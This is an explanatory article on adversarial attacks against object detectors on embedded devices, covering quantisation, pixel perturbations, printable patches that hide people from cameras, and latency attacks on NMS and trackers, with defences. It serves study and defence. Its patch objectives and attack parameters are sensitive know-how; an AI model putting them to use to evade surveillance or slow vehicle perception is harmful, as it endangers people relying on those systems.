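# Adversarial patches, quantisation and the robustness of object detectors on embedded hardware

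## What runs on the device, and what does quantisation change in it?

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a class ("person", "car") and a confidence score. Detectors run in security cameras, drones, robots and vehicles, often on an embedded device (also called an edge device), which is a computer that sits next to the sensor and has tight limits on power, memory and computation. To fit a detector onto such a device, engineers pick a small network and then usually quantise it, replacing its high-precision numbers with a small set of evenly spaced values.

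An attacker can also make a detector miss an object it would otherwise find, either by changing the pixels slightly or by printing a pattern on a shirt or a road sign. Most experiments that vary both the attack and the numerical precision use image classifiers, which return one label for the whole image and no bounding boxes. A result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kind of network, the precision and the hardware used.

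### One camera frame, start to finish

The YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") is a common choice for real-time object detection. Earlier two-stage detectors proposed regions of the image and then classified each one. Redmon and colleagues replaced this with a single pass that predicts boxes and classes together (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*).

Software first resizes each frame, commonly to 640 by 640 pixels, and rescales the brightness values to between 0 and 1. The frame then enters the backbone, a long stack of convolutions (small filters that slide across the image and respond to local patterns). The resolution falls from stage to stage while the number of channels grows. The filters contain fixed numbers called weights, and each layer passes the next a set of numbers called activations, which change with every image. A neck then merges coarse and fine feature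 maps, and a detection head turns the merged maps into boxes and class scores. In YOLOv4, which Guerrouj, Rodríguez Flórez and colleagues (2025) ran on two Nvidia boards for *Quantized Object Detection for Real-Time Inference on Embedded GPU Architectures*, the backbone is a network named CSPDarknet53 and the neck consists of two modules, SPP and PANet.

The head makes a prediction everywhere, whether or not anything is there. Ultralytics, the company that maintains several of the most popular YOLO versions, gives 8,400 candidate boxes per frame for its current model, YOLO26. That is one for each cell of three grids over a 640-pixel image, with 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells. With the 80 classes of COCO, the standard collection of labelled everyday photographs, each candidate consists of 84 numbers: four for the box and one score per class. (Older versions such as YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 also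 output an "objectness" score, an estimate that the cell holds any object at all, and multiply it into the class score.)

Nearly all 8,400 candidates are background. The software discards every box that scores below the confidence threshold, which is 0.25 in the live demo on the Ultralytics site. The remaining boxes still include duplicates, because neighbouring cells tend to detect the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains.

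Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 100 by 100 pixel squares, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 50 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.33. At a limit of 0.5, NMS deletes one box in the first case and keeps both in the second.

Some recent detectors can do without NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with two heads, trained together. One is a conventional head that produces many candidates per object and needs NMS. The other produces a single candidate per object, for at most 300 boxes per image, and doesn't need NMS. Embedded hardware mostly still uses NMS, however. Ultralytics lists several export formats, including those for Google's Edge TPU and Qualcomm's chips, that fall back to the conventional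 head when their operators cannot support the other one. It also switches the NMS-free head off for 8-bit exports to older versions of TensorRT, Nvidia's inference software. Since v8.4.142, the conventional head has been the default everywhere, for the sake of accuracy (Ultralytics, *New Release*). An attacker who targets a small quantised detector should therefore expect it to use a threshold and NMS.

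### Scoring a detector

Evaluators grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people drew. A predicted box counts as a true positive if its class is right and its IoU with a hand-drawn box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Otherwise it is a false positive, and an object without a matching box is a false negative. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, TP/(TP + FN).

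Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Lowering it raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) removes that dependence. The evaluator ranks all predictions for one class by score, goes down the list, and at each step adds the gain in recall multiplied by the precision at that point. Suppose an image set holds two cars and the ranked predictions are right, wrong, right. The first prediction lifts recall from 0 to 0.5 at precision 1, the second adds nothing, and the third lifts recall from 0.5 to 1 at precision 0.67. AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83.

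Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. The common variant mAP50-95 also averages over ten IoU levels from 0.50 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher. A device in the field uses one confidence threshold, while mAP summarises performance across all of them, so a change in mAP caused by an attack does not directly give the number of pedestrians that the device will miss.

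### Small networks and the chips under them

A compact detector is small enough to run on an embedded device. YOLO26 comes in five sizes. According to Ultralytics, the nano version has 2.4 million parameters, needs 5.5 billion arithmetic operations per image and reaches 40.9 mAP50-95 on COCO. The extra-large version has 55.7 million parameters, needs 194.4 billion operations and reaches 57.5. On an ordinary processor, the nano version takes 39 milliseconds per image and the extra-large version takes 526.

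Fewer and narrower layers account for much of the saving, but designers also change the layers themselves. Jabbar, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of Real-Time Object Detection on Edge Devices via Lightweight CNN Architectures*, trace many compact detectors back to the depthwise separable convolution, the building block of MobileNet backbones. An ordinary 3 × 3 convolution from 128 channels to 128 channels has 9 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 weights. The separable form first applies one 3 × 3 filter to each channel (1,152 weights) and then mixes the channels with 1 × 1 filters (16,384 weights). Its total of 17,536 weights is about an eighth of the ordinary convolution's. The classic example is SSD, another single-pass detector, with a MobileNet backbone. The paper's comparison also includes NanoDet-m, EfficientDet-D0 and YOLOv5s.

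Detection heads can be trimmed too. Since YOLOv8, Ultralytics detectors had described each side of a box with 16 numbers instead of one, but YOLO26 drops the module that does this. Jocher and colleagues calculate that removing it from YOLO11n cuts that model's arithmetic by 20%. Ultralytics says the announced successor, YOLO27, is not yet available. Sapkota and Karkee describe a preliminary design in which its nano and small versions remain convolutional while the larger ones move to transformers. Findings about large detectors may therefore soon apply less well to small ones than they do today.

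The embedded devices with the most memory are small GPU boards such as Nvidia's Jetson series. The Jetson AGX Xavier has 16 GB, and Guerrouj and colleagues cite work that runs it in 32-bit and 16-bit floating point (FP32 and FP16) and in 8-bit integers (INT8). Other chips run only quantised models. Jabbar and colleagues describe the Edge TPU on Google's Coral board as a chip for INT8 inference. Ultralytics' *Choose a Deployment Target* notes that the neural processor in Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips takes only quantised exports. The Ultralytics export path for Hailo accelerators converts the model to INT8 as a standard step.

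Microcontrollers are at the bottom of the range, with memory measured in kilobytes. The detector in *µYOLO* (Deutel, Mutschler and Teich, 2024) fits in less than 800 KB of flash storage and 350 KB of working memory on a small camera board, and processes 128 × 128 images at about 3.5 frames a second. *TinyissimoYOLO* (2023) presents a quantised detector for chips with as little as 0.5 MB for parameters. *Energy Constrained Hierarchical Underwater Monitoring via Local Multi-Agent RAG* (2026) uses the same design on a MAX78002 microcontroller and describes it as a strict sequence of convolutions and pooling, with at most about 128 channels and no neck to merge scales. Results from attacks on a 640-pixel YOLO may not apply to a network like this one.

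### The rounding rule

Networks normally come out of training with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which this literature calls full precision. At four bytes each, the 2.4 million parameters of YOLO26n take up 9.6 MB, close to the 9.5 MB file that Ultralytics' *Export for Deployment* reports. The same page gives 4.8 MB for FP16. FP16 is a shorter floating-point format, though, whose levels are not evenly spaced, and it is a much milder change than a conversion to integers. (The camera's own pixels are usually 8-bit integers already. Quantisation concerns the numbers inside the network.)

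The gain from integers is large. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, put the move from 32 to 8 bits at a factor of 4 in memory and a factor of 16 in the cost of matrix multiplication. The rule itself is short. To quantise a number x, divide it by a step size s, round to the nearest integer and add an offset z:

q = round(x/s) + z

To get back an approximation of x, reverse the steps:

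x̂ = s · (q − z)

With b bits, q can take 2^b integer values, from 0 to 2^b − 1, and anything below or above these limits is set to the nearer one. The step s depends on the range of values to be covered, and *Weight Equalizing Shift Scaler-Coupled Post-training Quantization* (2020) gives the usual formula, s = (max − min)/(2^b − 1).

Suppose a layer's activations range from 0 to 5.1 and one of them is 1.234. The range starts at zero, so z = 0.

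| Bits | Levels | Step s | 1.234/s | q | Recovered value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.02 | 61.7 | 62 | 1.24 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.34 | 3.63 | 4 | 1.36 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.73 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.466 |

The rounding error is at most half a step, which is 0.01 at 8 bits, 0.17 at 4 bits and 0.85 at 2 bits. Networks described as "quantised" can therefore differ greatly. An 8-bit network computes nearly the same function as the original, while a 2-bit network has only four values to represent the whole range from 0 to 5.1.

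The offset z, or zero-point, handles ranges that do not begin at zero. For a range from −1 to 4.1, the 8-bit step is again 0.02 and z is 50, so 1.234 becomes 62 + 50 = 112 and comes back as 1.24. Zero becomes 50 and comes back as exactly zero. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) explains that this matters because convolutions pad the edges of an image with zeros, and a zero that came back as 0.007 would add an error along every border.

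A second kind of error occurs when a value falls outside the range. If an unusual image drives an activation to 7.3, the rule clips it to 5.1, an error of 2.2. Doubling the range to 10.2 would prevent that, but it would also double the 8-bit step, so ordinary values would be rounded more coarsely. Nagel and colleagues treat the choice of range as a trade-off between clipping error and rounding error.

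The device multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations and adds the products in a wider register, typically of 32 bits, because their sum would overflow 8 bits. At every layer, it rounds the total back to 8 bits before passing it to the next. Many researchers never run this integer arithmetic but simulate it on an ordinary GPU, using floating-point numbers rounded to the quantised levels. The simulation is convenient and usually close, but Nagel and colleagues warn that it can differ from the real chip, for example where a layer is not properly quantised.

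### Before training ends or after

The engineer can take the range of the weights directly from their minimum and maximum, because the weights are fixed. The range of the activations is harder to determine because it depends on the image.

Post-training quantisation (PTQ) converts a finished model without retraining it. In dynamic PTQ, the software calculates the activation ranges while the model runs. In static PTQ, the engineer sets them in advance by calibration, which means running a sample of representative images through the full-precision model, recording each layer's activations and choosing a range for each layer. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) calibrated YOLO12 on 1,000 COCO photographs. On a desktop GPU, an RTX 2070, the nano model took 6.5 milliseconds per image with dynamic PTQ and 2.6 with static PTQ. The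 two versions ran under different software, so the method does not account for the whole gap, but engineers tend to choose static PTQ for embedded hardware because it is faster. Its ranges are fitted to the calibration images, so an input unlike any of them may cause the clipping just described.

Quantisation-aware training (QAT) includes rounding in the training process. Each forward pass uses rounded weights and activations, and the optimiser adjusts the underlying full-precision weights until the network works well despite the rounding. Training follows the gradient, which measures how the error changes when a value changes slightly. The graph of a rounding function is a staircase, flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps, so its gradient is zero or undefined. The standard remedy, the straight-through estimator, rounds in the forward pass but computes gradients in the backward pass as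 if no rounding had taken place.

QAT needs labelled data and more computation than PTQ, and according to Nagel and colleagues it is worthwhile mainly below 8 bits, where PTQ loses more accuracy. QAT can be used at very low bit widths. In *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks*, Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues (2023) used it to shrink a classifier of about a million parameters from 4 MB at full precision to 410 KB. The full-precision version could not fit their target, an STM32H7 microcontroller with at most 1 MB of working memory.

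### What counts as an attack, and as a success

A pixel-level perturbation is a faint change, limited in size, that an attacker spreads over the whole image to cause an error. The attacker looks for the change δ that maximises L(θ, x + δ, y) while keeping the size of δ within a small limit ε, in a slightly expanded version of the notation of Ayaz and colleagues. Here x is the image, y the correct answer, θ the network's weights and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, often printable, that is optimised to cause an error and covers a small region of the image. The attacker may change the pixels in that region by any amount, but no others. A white-box attacker can read the target's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has to work from the target's outputs or from some other model. An attack transfers when it succeeds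 on a model other than the one it was made on.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended failure. Comparisons go wrong most easily here, because what counts as a failure depends on the task and, for detectors, on the score threshold. For a classifier, the failure is a wrong label, and the label with the highest score is the answer however low that score is. For a detector, the failure is usually a missed object, which means that no box has the right class, enough overlap with the object and a score above the threshold. If a patch lowers a person's score from 0.81 to 0.22, the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.25 but fails at 0.20.

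The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how successes are counted. If a photograph shows four people and a patch hides one of them, the rate is 25% per person, 100% if one missed person makes the image a success, and 0% if all four must be missed. Compact detectors also miss many objects without any attack, so a fair count should include only objects that the detector found before the attack. An ASR of 60% on a classifier measures something different from an ASR of 60% on a detector, and there is no way to convert one to the other.

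Quantisation matters because the attacker and the victim often hold different versions of the same network. Gradients are easiest to obtain from a full-precision model, and anyone can download one for popular detectors. Ultralytics, for example, publishes the trained weights of YOLO26. The target camera may run an INT8 conversion of those weights, with ranges set from calibration images that the attacker has never seen. In that case, an attack developed on the full-precision model has to transfer to a slightly different function, even though both models are nominally the same detector.

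Rounding can remove or amplify the change an attack makes to an activation. In the earlier 4-bit example, 1.234 rounds to 1.36. If an attack raises that activation to 1.5, it still rounds to 1.36, so the change is lost. If the attack lowers it to 1.18, it rounds to 1.02, and a change of 0.054 becomes one of 0.34.

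## How can a small change to the image make a detector fail?

To make a detector miss a person, an attacker has to work out which pixels to brighten and which to darken. An attacker with a copy of the network can do this using its gradient, much as training uses a gradient to work out how to improve the weights.

### Training in reverse

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, built their attack on this symmetry. In training, the images stay fixed and an optimiser changes the weights until the loss is small. In TOG (short for Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient), the weights stay fixed and the optimiser changes the image. The attacker first chooses the output the detector should give, O*, for example an empty list of boxes, and then repeats one step:

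x′ ← clip(x′ − α · sign(∇L(x′, O*)))

Here x′ is the altered image, L is the detector's training loss, and ∇L is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so each colour value moves up or down by the same small step α. The clip operation pulls back any value that has moved further than ε from the original. Chow and colleagues ran ten steps with ε = 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

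A change this small can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. A 640 by 640 colour image contains 1,228,800 values. Suppose, as a simplification, that increasing any one of them by 1 shifts the raw score of a "person" box by 0.0001, up for some values and down for others. If the attacker moves every value by 0.031 in the harmful direction, the raw score falls by 0.031 × 0.0001 × 1,228,800, or about 3.8. After the network converts the raw score to a confidence between 0 and 1, this fall is enough to lower the confidence from 0.90 to 0.17. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the raw score by only 0.003, because the contributions nearly cancel. Real networks are not linear, so the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step.

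*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared random noise with a perturbation optimised to create false detections, using YOLOv10-n at full precision. Across six street frames, the detector averaged 7.5 detections per frame on the clean images, 7.3 and 7.7 with two kinds of random noise, and 10.5 with an optimised perturbation of the same size. Six frames are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the pattern fits the arithmetic.

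The attacks in the TOG experiments wiped out almost all of the detectors' accuracy. The table gives mAP in per cent on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, another standard photo collection.

| Detector | Test set | No attack | Objects vanish | False objects | Wrong class | One pattern for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 backbone | VOC | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7–4.6 | 14.2 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone | VOC | 72.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.5–3.8 | 20.4 |
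| SSD, 300-pixel input | VOC | 78.1 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 0.8–2.8 | 31.8 |
| SSD, 512-pixel input | VOC | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 0.8–2.2 | 46.2 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 backbone | COCO | 54.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.9–7.0 | 12.7 |

The MobileNet version is the closest to what an embedded device would run, and it did no better than the larger YOLOv3. Chow and colleagues computed all of these attacks on a desktop graphics card with the detectors' default settings, so the figures do not measure the effect of integer arithmetic.

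The last column is for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. It is weaker than a perturbation made for one image, but much faster to use. Making a vanishing attack for a single image took 0.37 seconds, which is too slow to keep up with a camera that delivers a new frame every 0.033 seconds (30 frames a second). The universal pattern for the MobileNet detector took eight hours to prepare, but only 0.0014 seconds to apply. Chow and colleagues call this a black-box attack because it needs no access to the detector at run time. However, they trained the pattern on the gradients of the detector they attacked, so the result is still white-box and does not show what an attacker without that access could do.

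### Five kinds of failure

A detector outputs boxes, classes and scores, and an attacker can target any of them through the choice of loss. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, a follow-up paper by Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), separated these losses and defined a success rate for several of the failures.

An attacker can make a detector miss an object by lowering the scores of all the boxes around it below the confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and a detector proposes three boxes around one pedestrian, with scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.38. Normally, NMS keeps the 0.71 box and deletes the other two as duplicates. If a perturbation changes the scores to 0.24, 0.21 and 0.27, the detector still reports the pedestrian, through the box that used to be the weakest. If that box's score falls by another 0.03, the pedestrian disappears from the output, even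 though all three boxes still have scores above 0.2. The attacker therefore has to watch the highest remaining score, and can stop as soon as it is below the threshold.

**The detector reports an object that isn't there.** The attacker raises the scores of background boxes until some pass the threshold. The follow-up paper counts this attack as a success if the image has even one more box than before, but it counts vanishing per object. A 90% fabrication rate is therefore not directly comparable to a 90% vanishing rate.

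**The detector gives the wrong class.** The box stays in place, but another class scores higher than the correct one. In one TOG example, the detector labels a stop sign "umbrella" and still labels a nearby person correctly. Under the definition in the follow-up paper, an object has vanished only if no box of any class covers it, so a person relabelled as a dog has not vanished, even though an alarm that responds only to people would not go off.

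**The box is in the wrong place.** The RAP attack, which Chow and colleagues included in their comparison, adds a term that pushes the predicted box coordinates away from the correct ones. If the box's IoU with the real object drops below 0.5, the usual scoring counts both a false positive and a missed object. RAP reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, from 67.4 to 4.8. It also lowers the objectness scores, so the misplaced boxes account for only part of that drop.

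**The detector takes too long.** An attacker can flood the software with candidate boxes so that the detections arrive late, whether or not they are correct. This attack targets the processing steps that follow the neural network, and the separate literature on it is covered below.

### Why the first patch failed on detectors

Pixel-level perturbations suit an attacker who can edit the image between the camera and the network, but few can. Resizing the image can also weaken them. In the follow-up paper, Chow and colleagues computed perturbations for the MobileNet version of YOLOv3 at 416 by 416 pixels and cut its mAP from 71.8 to 0.4. When they resized the same attacked images to 352 by 352, mAP recovered to 33.4, about half of its normal value at that size. A pattern on a real object also has to survive changes in distance, angle and light.

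In 2017, Brown and colleagues at Google addressed that problem for image classifiers with the first adversarial patch. They looked for the patch P that maximises

E over x, l, t of [log Pr(target class | A(P, x, l, t))]

The function A pastes the patch onto image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. E is the expectation, in practice an average over many random draws. Because the image, location and transformation vary from draw to draw, the optimiser can only improve the average by finding a pattern that works in most of them. One such patch made classifiers label almost any scene "toaster".

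The toaster patch did not work on detectors. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted it into a street scene, and Faster R-CNN still recognised all of the objects. A classifier gives one label to the whole image, so the patch only has to outweigh everything else in the picture. Faster R-CNN classifies about 20,000 regions of the image separately. The patch may make the detector label the region it occupies as a toaster, but a car at the other end of the street is in a different region, which is scored separately.

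Liu and colleagues responded by changing the loss so that their patch, DPatch, attacks the box coordinates and the class together. In the targeted version, the optimiser uses a false annotation for every training image, with a single object located exactly where the patch is and a class chosen by the attacker. It then minimises the detector's ordinary loss against that annotation, which requires a confident box on the patch and no boxes anywhere else. In the untargeted version, the optimiser maximises the loss against the real boxes and labels.

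Liu and colleagues reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 75.1 to 1.0 by placing a 20-by-20-pixel patch, with "tv" as its target class, in the corner of the image. The patch does not have to touch an object to suppress it, since the deep layers of the network combine information from large parts of the image. They also counted where the detectors' proposed regions fell, and found that the regions clustered on the patch instead of spreading over the whole image as they did without it.

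The results varied more than the headline figure shows. With "cow" as the target class, mAP again fell below 1, but Faster R-CNN kept a mAP of about 25 with "bike" and 34 with "boat". Liu and colleagues give a mAP of 0 for the untargeted patch on YOLO, although their figures for the 20 separate classes average 3.4. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. A more important caveat is that false boxes also lower mAP, so hidden objects may not account for the whole drop.

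### A patch that hides a person

A pattern in the corner of the image is of no practical use to a burglar. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) wanted a cardboard patch, about 40 cm square, that a person could hold in front of the body to avoid detection. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had concentrated on stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in clothing, build and pose, and have no fixed spot where the patch can go.

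Their objective has become the standard form for detector patches. Written out with its average, it is to find the patch P that minimises

E over x, t of [L_obj(A(P, x, t))] + α · L_nps + β · L_tv

L_obj is the detection loss, here the highest objectness score that the detector, YOLOv2, gives anywhere in the image. Using the maximum addresses the problem in the pedestrian example above, where one remaining box was enough for the person to be detected.

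The average runs over photographs of many different people and over random transformations t. Thys and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, varied its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise. Without these variations, the patch could end up depending on details found in only one photograph.

L_nps, the non-printability score, keeps the patch's colours within the range of a printer. It adds up the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour in a list of printable ones. A screen can show an intense green that a printer can only render as a duller one. An attack that depended on the intense green would be weaker on paper, so the score penalises every such pixel during optimisation.

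L_tv, the total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

L_tv = Σ √((p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²)

Speckled areas add a lot to this sum and flat areas add nothing, so a low sum gives a smooth patch with larger shapes, which a distant camera can still resolve. If the weights α and β are too high, the patch is smooth and easy to print but doesn't hide anyone. If they are too low, the optimiser finds a pattern that works only on a screen.

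Thys and colleagues compared three versions of the detection loss: one lowered the objectness score, another the score for the class "person", and the third the product of the two. They pasted the patches digitally onto people in the test images of the Inria pedestrian dataset and ran YOLOv2 at a confidence threshold of 0.4.

| Patch | Recall (%) | People hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
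| Random noise | 87.1 | 12.9 |
| Lowers the class score | 77.6 | 22.4 |
| Lowers objectness × class score | 39.3 | 60.7 |
| Lowers objectness | 26.5 | 73.5 |

Recall without a patch is 100% because Thys and colleagues used the detector's own output on the clean images as the correct answer. The right-hand column is therefore an attack success rate per person, counted only over people the detector had found in the clean images. Covering part of the body with a square of random noise hid 13% of the people, so 13% is the baseline for the other rows.

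The patch trained with the class loss did little better than noise. Lowering the "person" score leaves the box in place, and the detector can then assign it another class. One of the patches that used the class score resembled a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. Lowering objectness removes the box whatever its class. Thys and colleagues also expected a patch trained to lower objectness to depend less on the list of classes a detector had learned.

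The comparison in these older experiments does not carry over directly to current models. Recent Ultralytics detectors have no objectness output, so an attacker has to lower the class scores instead. A low score for every class has the same effect as low objectness had in older detectors. Attackers still use the same basic method, a detection loss averaged over images and transformations, with penalties for colours and patterns that would not reproduce in print. The resulting patch may be less effective once printed, and it may not work on a detector other than the one it was made for.

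### Making the detector late

For a vehicle or a drone, a late result can be as bad as a wrong one. The main network is hard to slow down, because it performs the same operations for an empty street as for a crowd. NMS, however, compares boxes with one another, so its running time depends on what is in the image.

*Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023; presented at CVPR 2024) traces the running time of non-maximum suppression (NMS) to two steps: calculating the overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), of every pair of boxes, and deleting the duplicates. Both take time proportional to the square of the number of boxes. Thirty boxes form 435 pairs, and 24,000 boxes form about 288 million. This growth goes unnoticed on ordinary photographs because, below a certain number of boxes, fixed overheads dominate and the running time is flat.

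Two earlier latency attacks, Daedalus and Phantom Sponge, created false boxes and were also designed to keep them small and far apart, so that NMS would not delete them. Chen and colleagues tested whether this extra step was worthwhile, using artificial boxes on an Nvidia Jetson NX. Increasing the number of candidates raised the NMS time by up to 20 times. For a fixed number of candidates, NMS took only twice as long when it deleted none of them as when it deleted nearly all of them. The comparisons take time even if NMS then deletes every false box.

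Overload therefore drops the terms for size and position and maximises only the summed confidence of all the candidates. A reward that flattens out as confidence rises makes the optimiser concentrate on boxes still below the threshold, whereas one that grows steeper makes it keep raising the confidence of boxes already above it, which adds no work for NMS. With a logarithmic reward, the image with the median processing time sent 22,273 boxes into NMS, compared with 6,934 with a squared reward. Chen and colleagues also divide the image into a grid and direct the changes towards cells that have few false boxes so far.

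They measured the effect on a Jetson NX with two compact detectors, YOLOv5s and YOLOv5n, compiled with Nvidia's TensorRT. The median time per image rose from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds for YOLOv5s and from 11.5 to 128.9 for YOLOv5n. In a simulated pipeline that processed 1,000 images, the average for YOLOv5s rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds, the tenfold slowdown for which the paper is known, and its frame rate fell from 43.5 to 4.3 frames a second. YOLOv5n slowed by a factor of about seven, from 20 to 135 milliseconds. The attack also works without altering every frame, since YOLOv5s slowed to 12.3 frames a second when only a quarter of the images carried the perturbation.

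The effect was smaller on faster hardware, but in the same test the time on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre card, still rose from 16 to 54 milliseconds.

The attack is white-box and digital, and Chen and colleagues found that it did not transfer between YOLOv5 models. It is also easy to notice, because it drives the detector's mAP below 0.001. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, warn that a latency attack can leave the predictions intact and so escape a monitor that only checks accuracy. The figures Chen and colleagues list for Phantom Sponge suggest that it is hard to preserve the predictions while causing a severe slowdown. When 9,000 boxes entered NMS, 77% of the original detections survived, but only 18% survived with 19,000 boxes.

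### Capping the boxes or retraining the network

The obvious remedy is to limit the number of boxes. In their survey, Gu and colleagues stress that it matters where the limit is applied. Limiting the boxes that enter NMS bounds the number of comparisons, whereas limiting those that leave it only shortens the output list after the comparisons are done. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, object that even a well-placed limit is difficult to set. A high limit lets the false boxes through, while a low one makes a detector that counts people in a crowd discard real ones.

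Wang and colleagues instead retrain the detector not to produce the false boxes. Their method, Underload, is a form of adversarial training: at each step, they perturb the training images to make the current network fail, then adjust the weights so that it gives the right answer anyway. They chose the objectness loss for the perturbation because changes made with it had nearly the same effect on the network as changes made with Overload's loss. The similarity was between 0.875 and 0.95, where 1 means identical, compared with at most 0.2 for the class loss. They also noticed that false boxes appear in the background before they appear on real objects, so Underload concentrates the perturbation there, which interferes less with what the network has learned about the objects.

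The amount of training depends on the device. If C is the number of boxes entering NMS, Wang and colleagues require

a · C² + b · C < T − T_backbone

where T is the time allowed per frame, T_backbone is the time the network itself takes, a reflects how fast the chip computes IoU and b how fast it moves data between its processors. At 30 frames a second, T is 33.3 milliseconds. On Jetson boards the squared term dominates, because they have few processor cores. On desktop cards the bottleneck shifts to moving the data. (The solution for C printed in the paper has a sign error, under which a longer time allowance would permit fewer boxes, but the condition itself is sound.)

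On a Jetson Orin NX under attack, retraining raised the speed from 13 to 43 frames a second. The latter is the figure for the slowest of the three YOLO generations, which took 13, 17 and 23 milliseconds per image after retraining. Wang and colleagues also exported two detectors to TensorRT in FP32 and timed them on two boards, in milliseconds per image:

| Detector | Board | Original, clean | Original, Overload | Retrained, Overload |
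|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | Jetson Orin NX | 19.2 | 87.7 | 19.9 |
| YOLOv5s | Jetson Xavier NX | 30.8 | 418.5 | 31.0 |
| YOLOv8s | Jetson Orin NX | 18.2 | 21.7 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv8s | Jetson Xavier NX | 42.2 | 45.7 | 40.3 |

The defence removed almost all of the delay. Surprisingly, YOLOv8s barely slowed down even without protection. A likely reason is that YOLOv8 proposes only 8,400 boxes per image, while YOLOv5 proposes up to 25,200, and a third as many boxes form a ninth as many pairs. The conventional head of YOLO26 also proposes 8,400 boxes, so the tenfold figure probably overstates the danger for newer detectors in this line.

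Retraining lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On PASCAL VOC, YOLOv5s lost 4.4 points of mAP50 (from 73.3 to 68.9), which Wang and colleagues present as a reasonable trade-off for raising its mAP50 under Overload from 4.5 to 53.3. The same detector lost 7.7 points on COCO and 16.1 (from 50.7 to 34.6) on BDD, a set of driving scenes with many small vehicles and pedestrians. Driving is also the use in which a delay is most dangerous. The three attacks in the evaluation, Daedalus, Phantom Sponge and Overload, all predate the defence, and an adaptive attacker might find another way to create false boxes.

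### Without NMS, the load moves to the tracker

Detectors that don't use NMS should avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues did a first test of this with DETR and RT-DETR, two transformer detectors that output a fixed number of boxes and don't need NMS. They tiled copies of a single object into images with up to 100 objects, and the running time hardly changed on a desktop graphics card or a Jetson Orin NX. However, these were ordinary images with many objects, not attacks.

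In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues used the attack to try to slow down three detectors that run without NMS (YOLOv10-n, YOLO26-n and RT-DETR-l). They ran the detectors in FP16 on a Jetson AGX Orin, using real driving videos from KITTI. The time for the detector itself stayed within 1% of normal at every attack strength, so the NMS-free design works as far as the detector alone is concerned.

A vehicle also needs a tracker, which links the boxes from one frame to the next so that each car or pedestrian keeps its identity. The tracker compares every object it is already following with every new detection, so 10 of each require 100 comparisons and 100 of each require 10,000. False detections that match nothing can start new tracks, which add to the work in the following frames. TrackFlood therefore maximises the number of detections above the threshold and rewards those that are spread out,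 because boxes piled on the same spot would merge into one track.

For each detector, Gu and colleagues trained one universal perturbation and tested it on 593 new frames. When the perturbation could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, the total time for detection and tracking with ByteTrack, a common tracker, rose by a factor of 1.47 for YOLOv10-n, 1.18 for YOLO26-n and 1.09 for RT-DETR-l. No frame missed the deadline of 33 milliseconds. With a limit of 32 levels, YOLOv10-n with ByteTrack took 6.9 times as long and missed 62% of its deadlines. With two more demanding trackers, it took over 13 times as long and missed every deadline. YOLO26-n was harder to flood with detections. Raising the limit from 16 to 32 levels increased its output only from 88 to 98 detections per frame, and its slowdown with ByteTrack levelled off at a factor of about 3.1.

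The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on how much spare time the system has. A slowdown factor of 1.47 is harmless if the vehicle normally finishes well before its deadline, but it could cause a failure on a slower board that only just keeps up. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier attack of this type, SlowTrack, which raised the crash rate of a camera-based driving system to 95%. It targeted trackers fed by detectors that still used NMS.

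Gu and colleagues also tested a limit on the number of detections that can enter the tracker. The limit restored most of the lost speed on the same Jetson board but rejected a noticeable number of detections in unattacked frames.

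## How well do patches work once they are printed and filmed?

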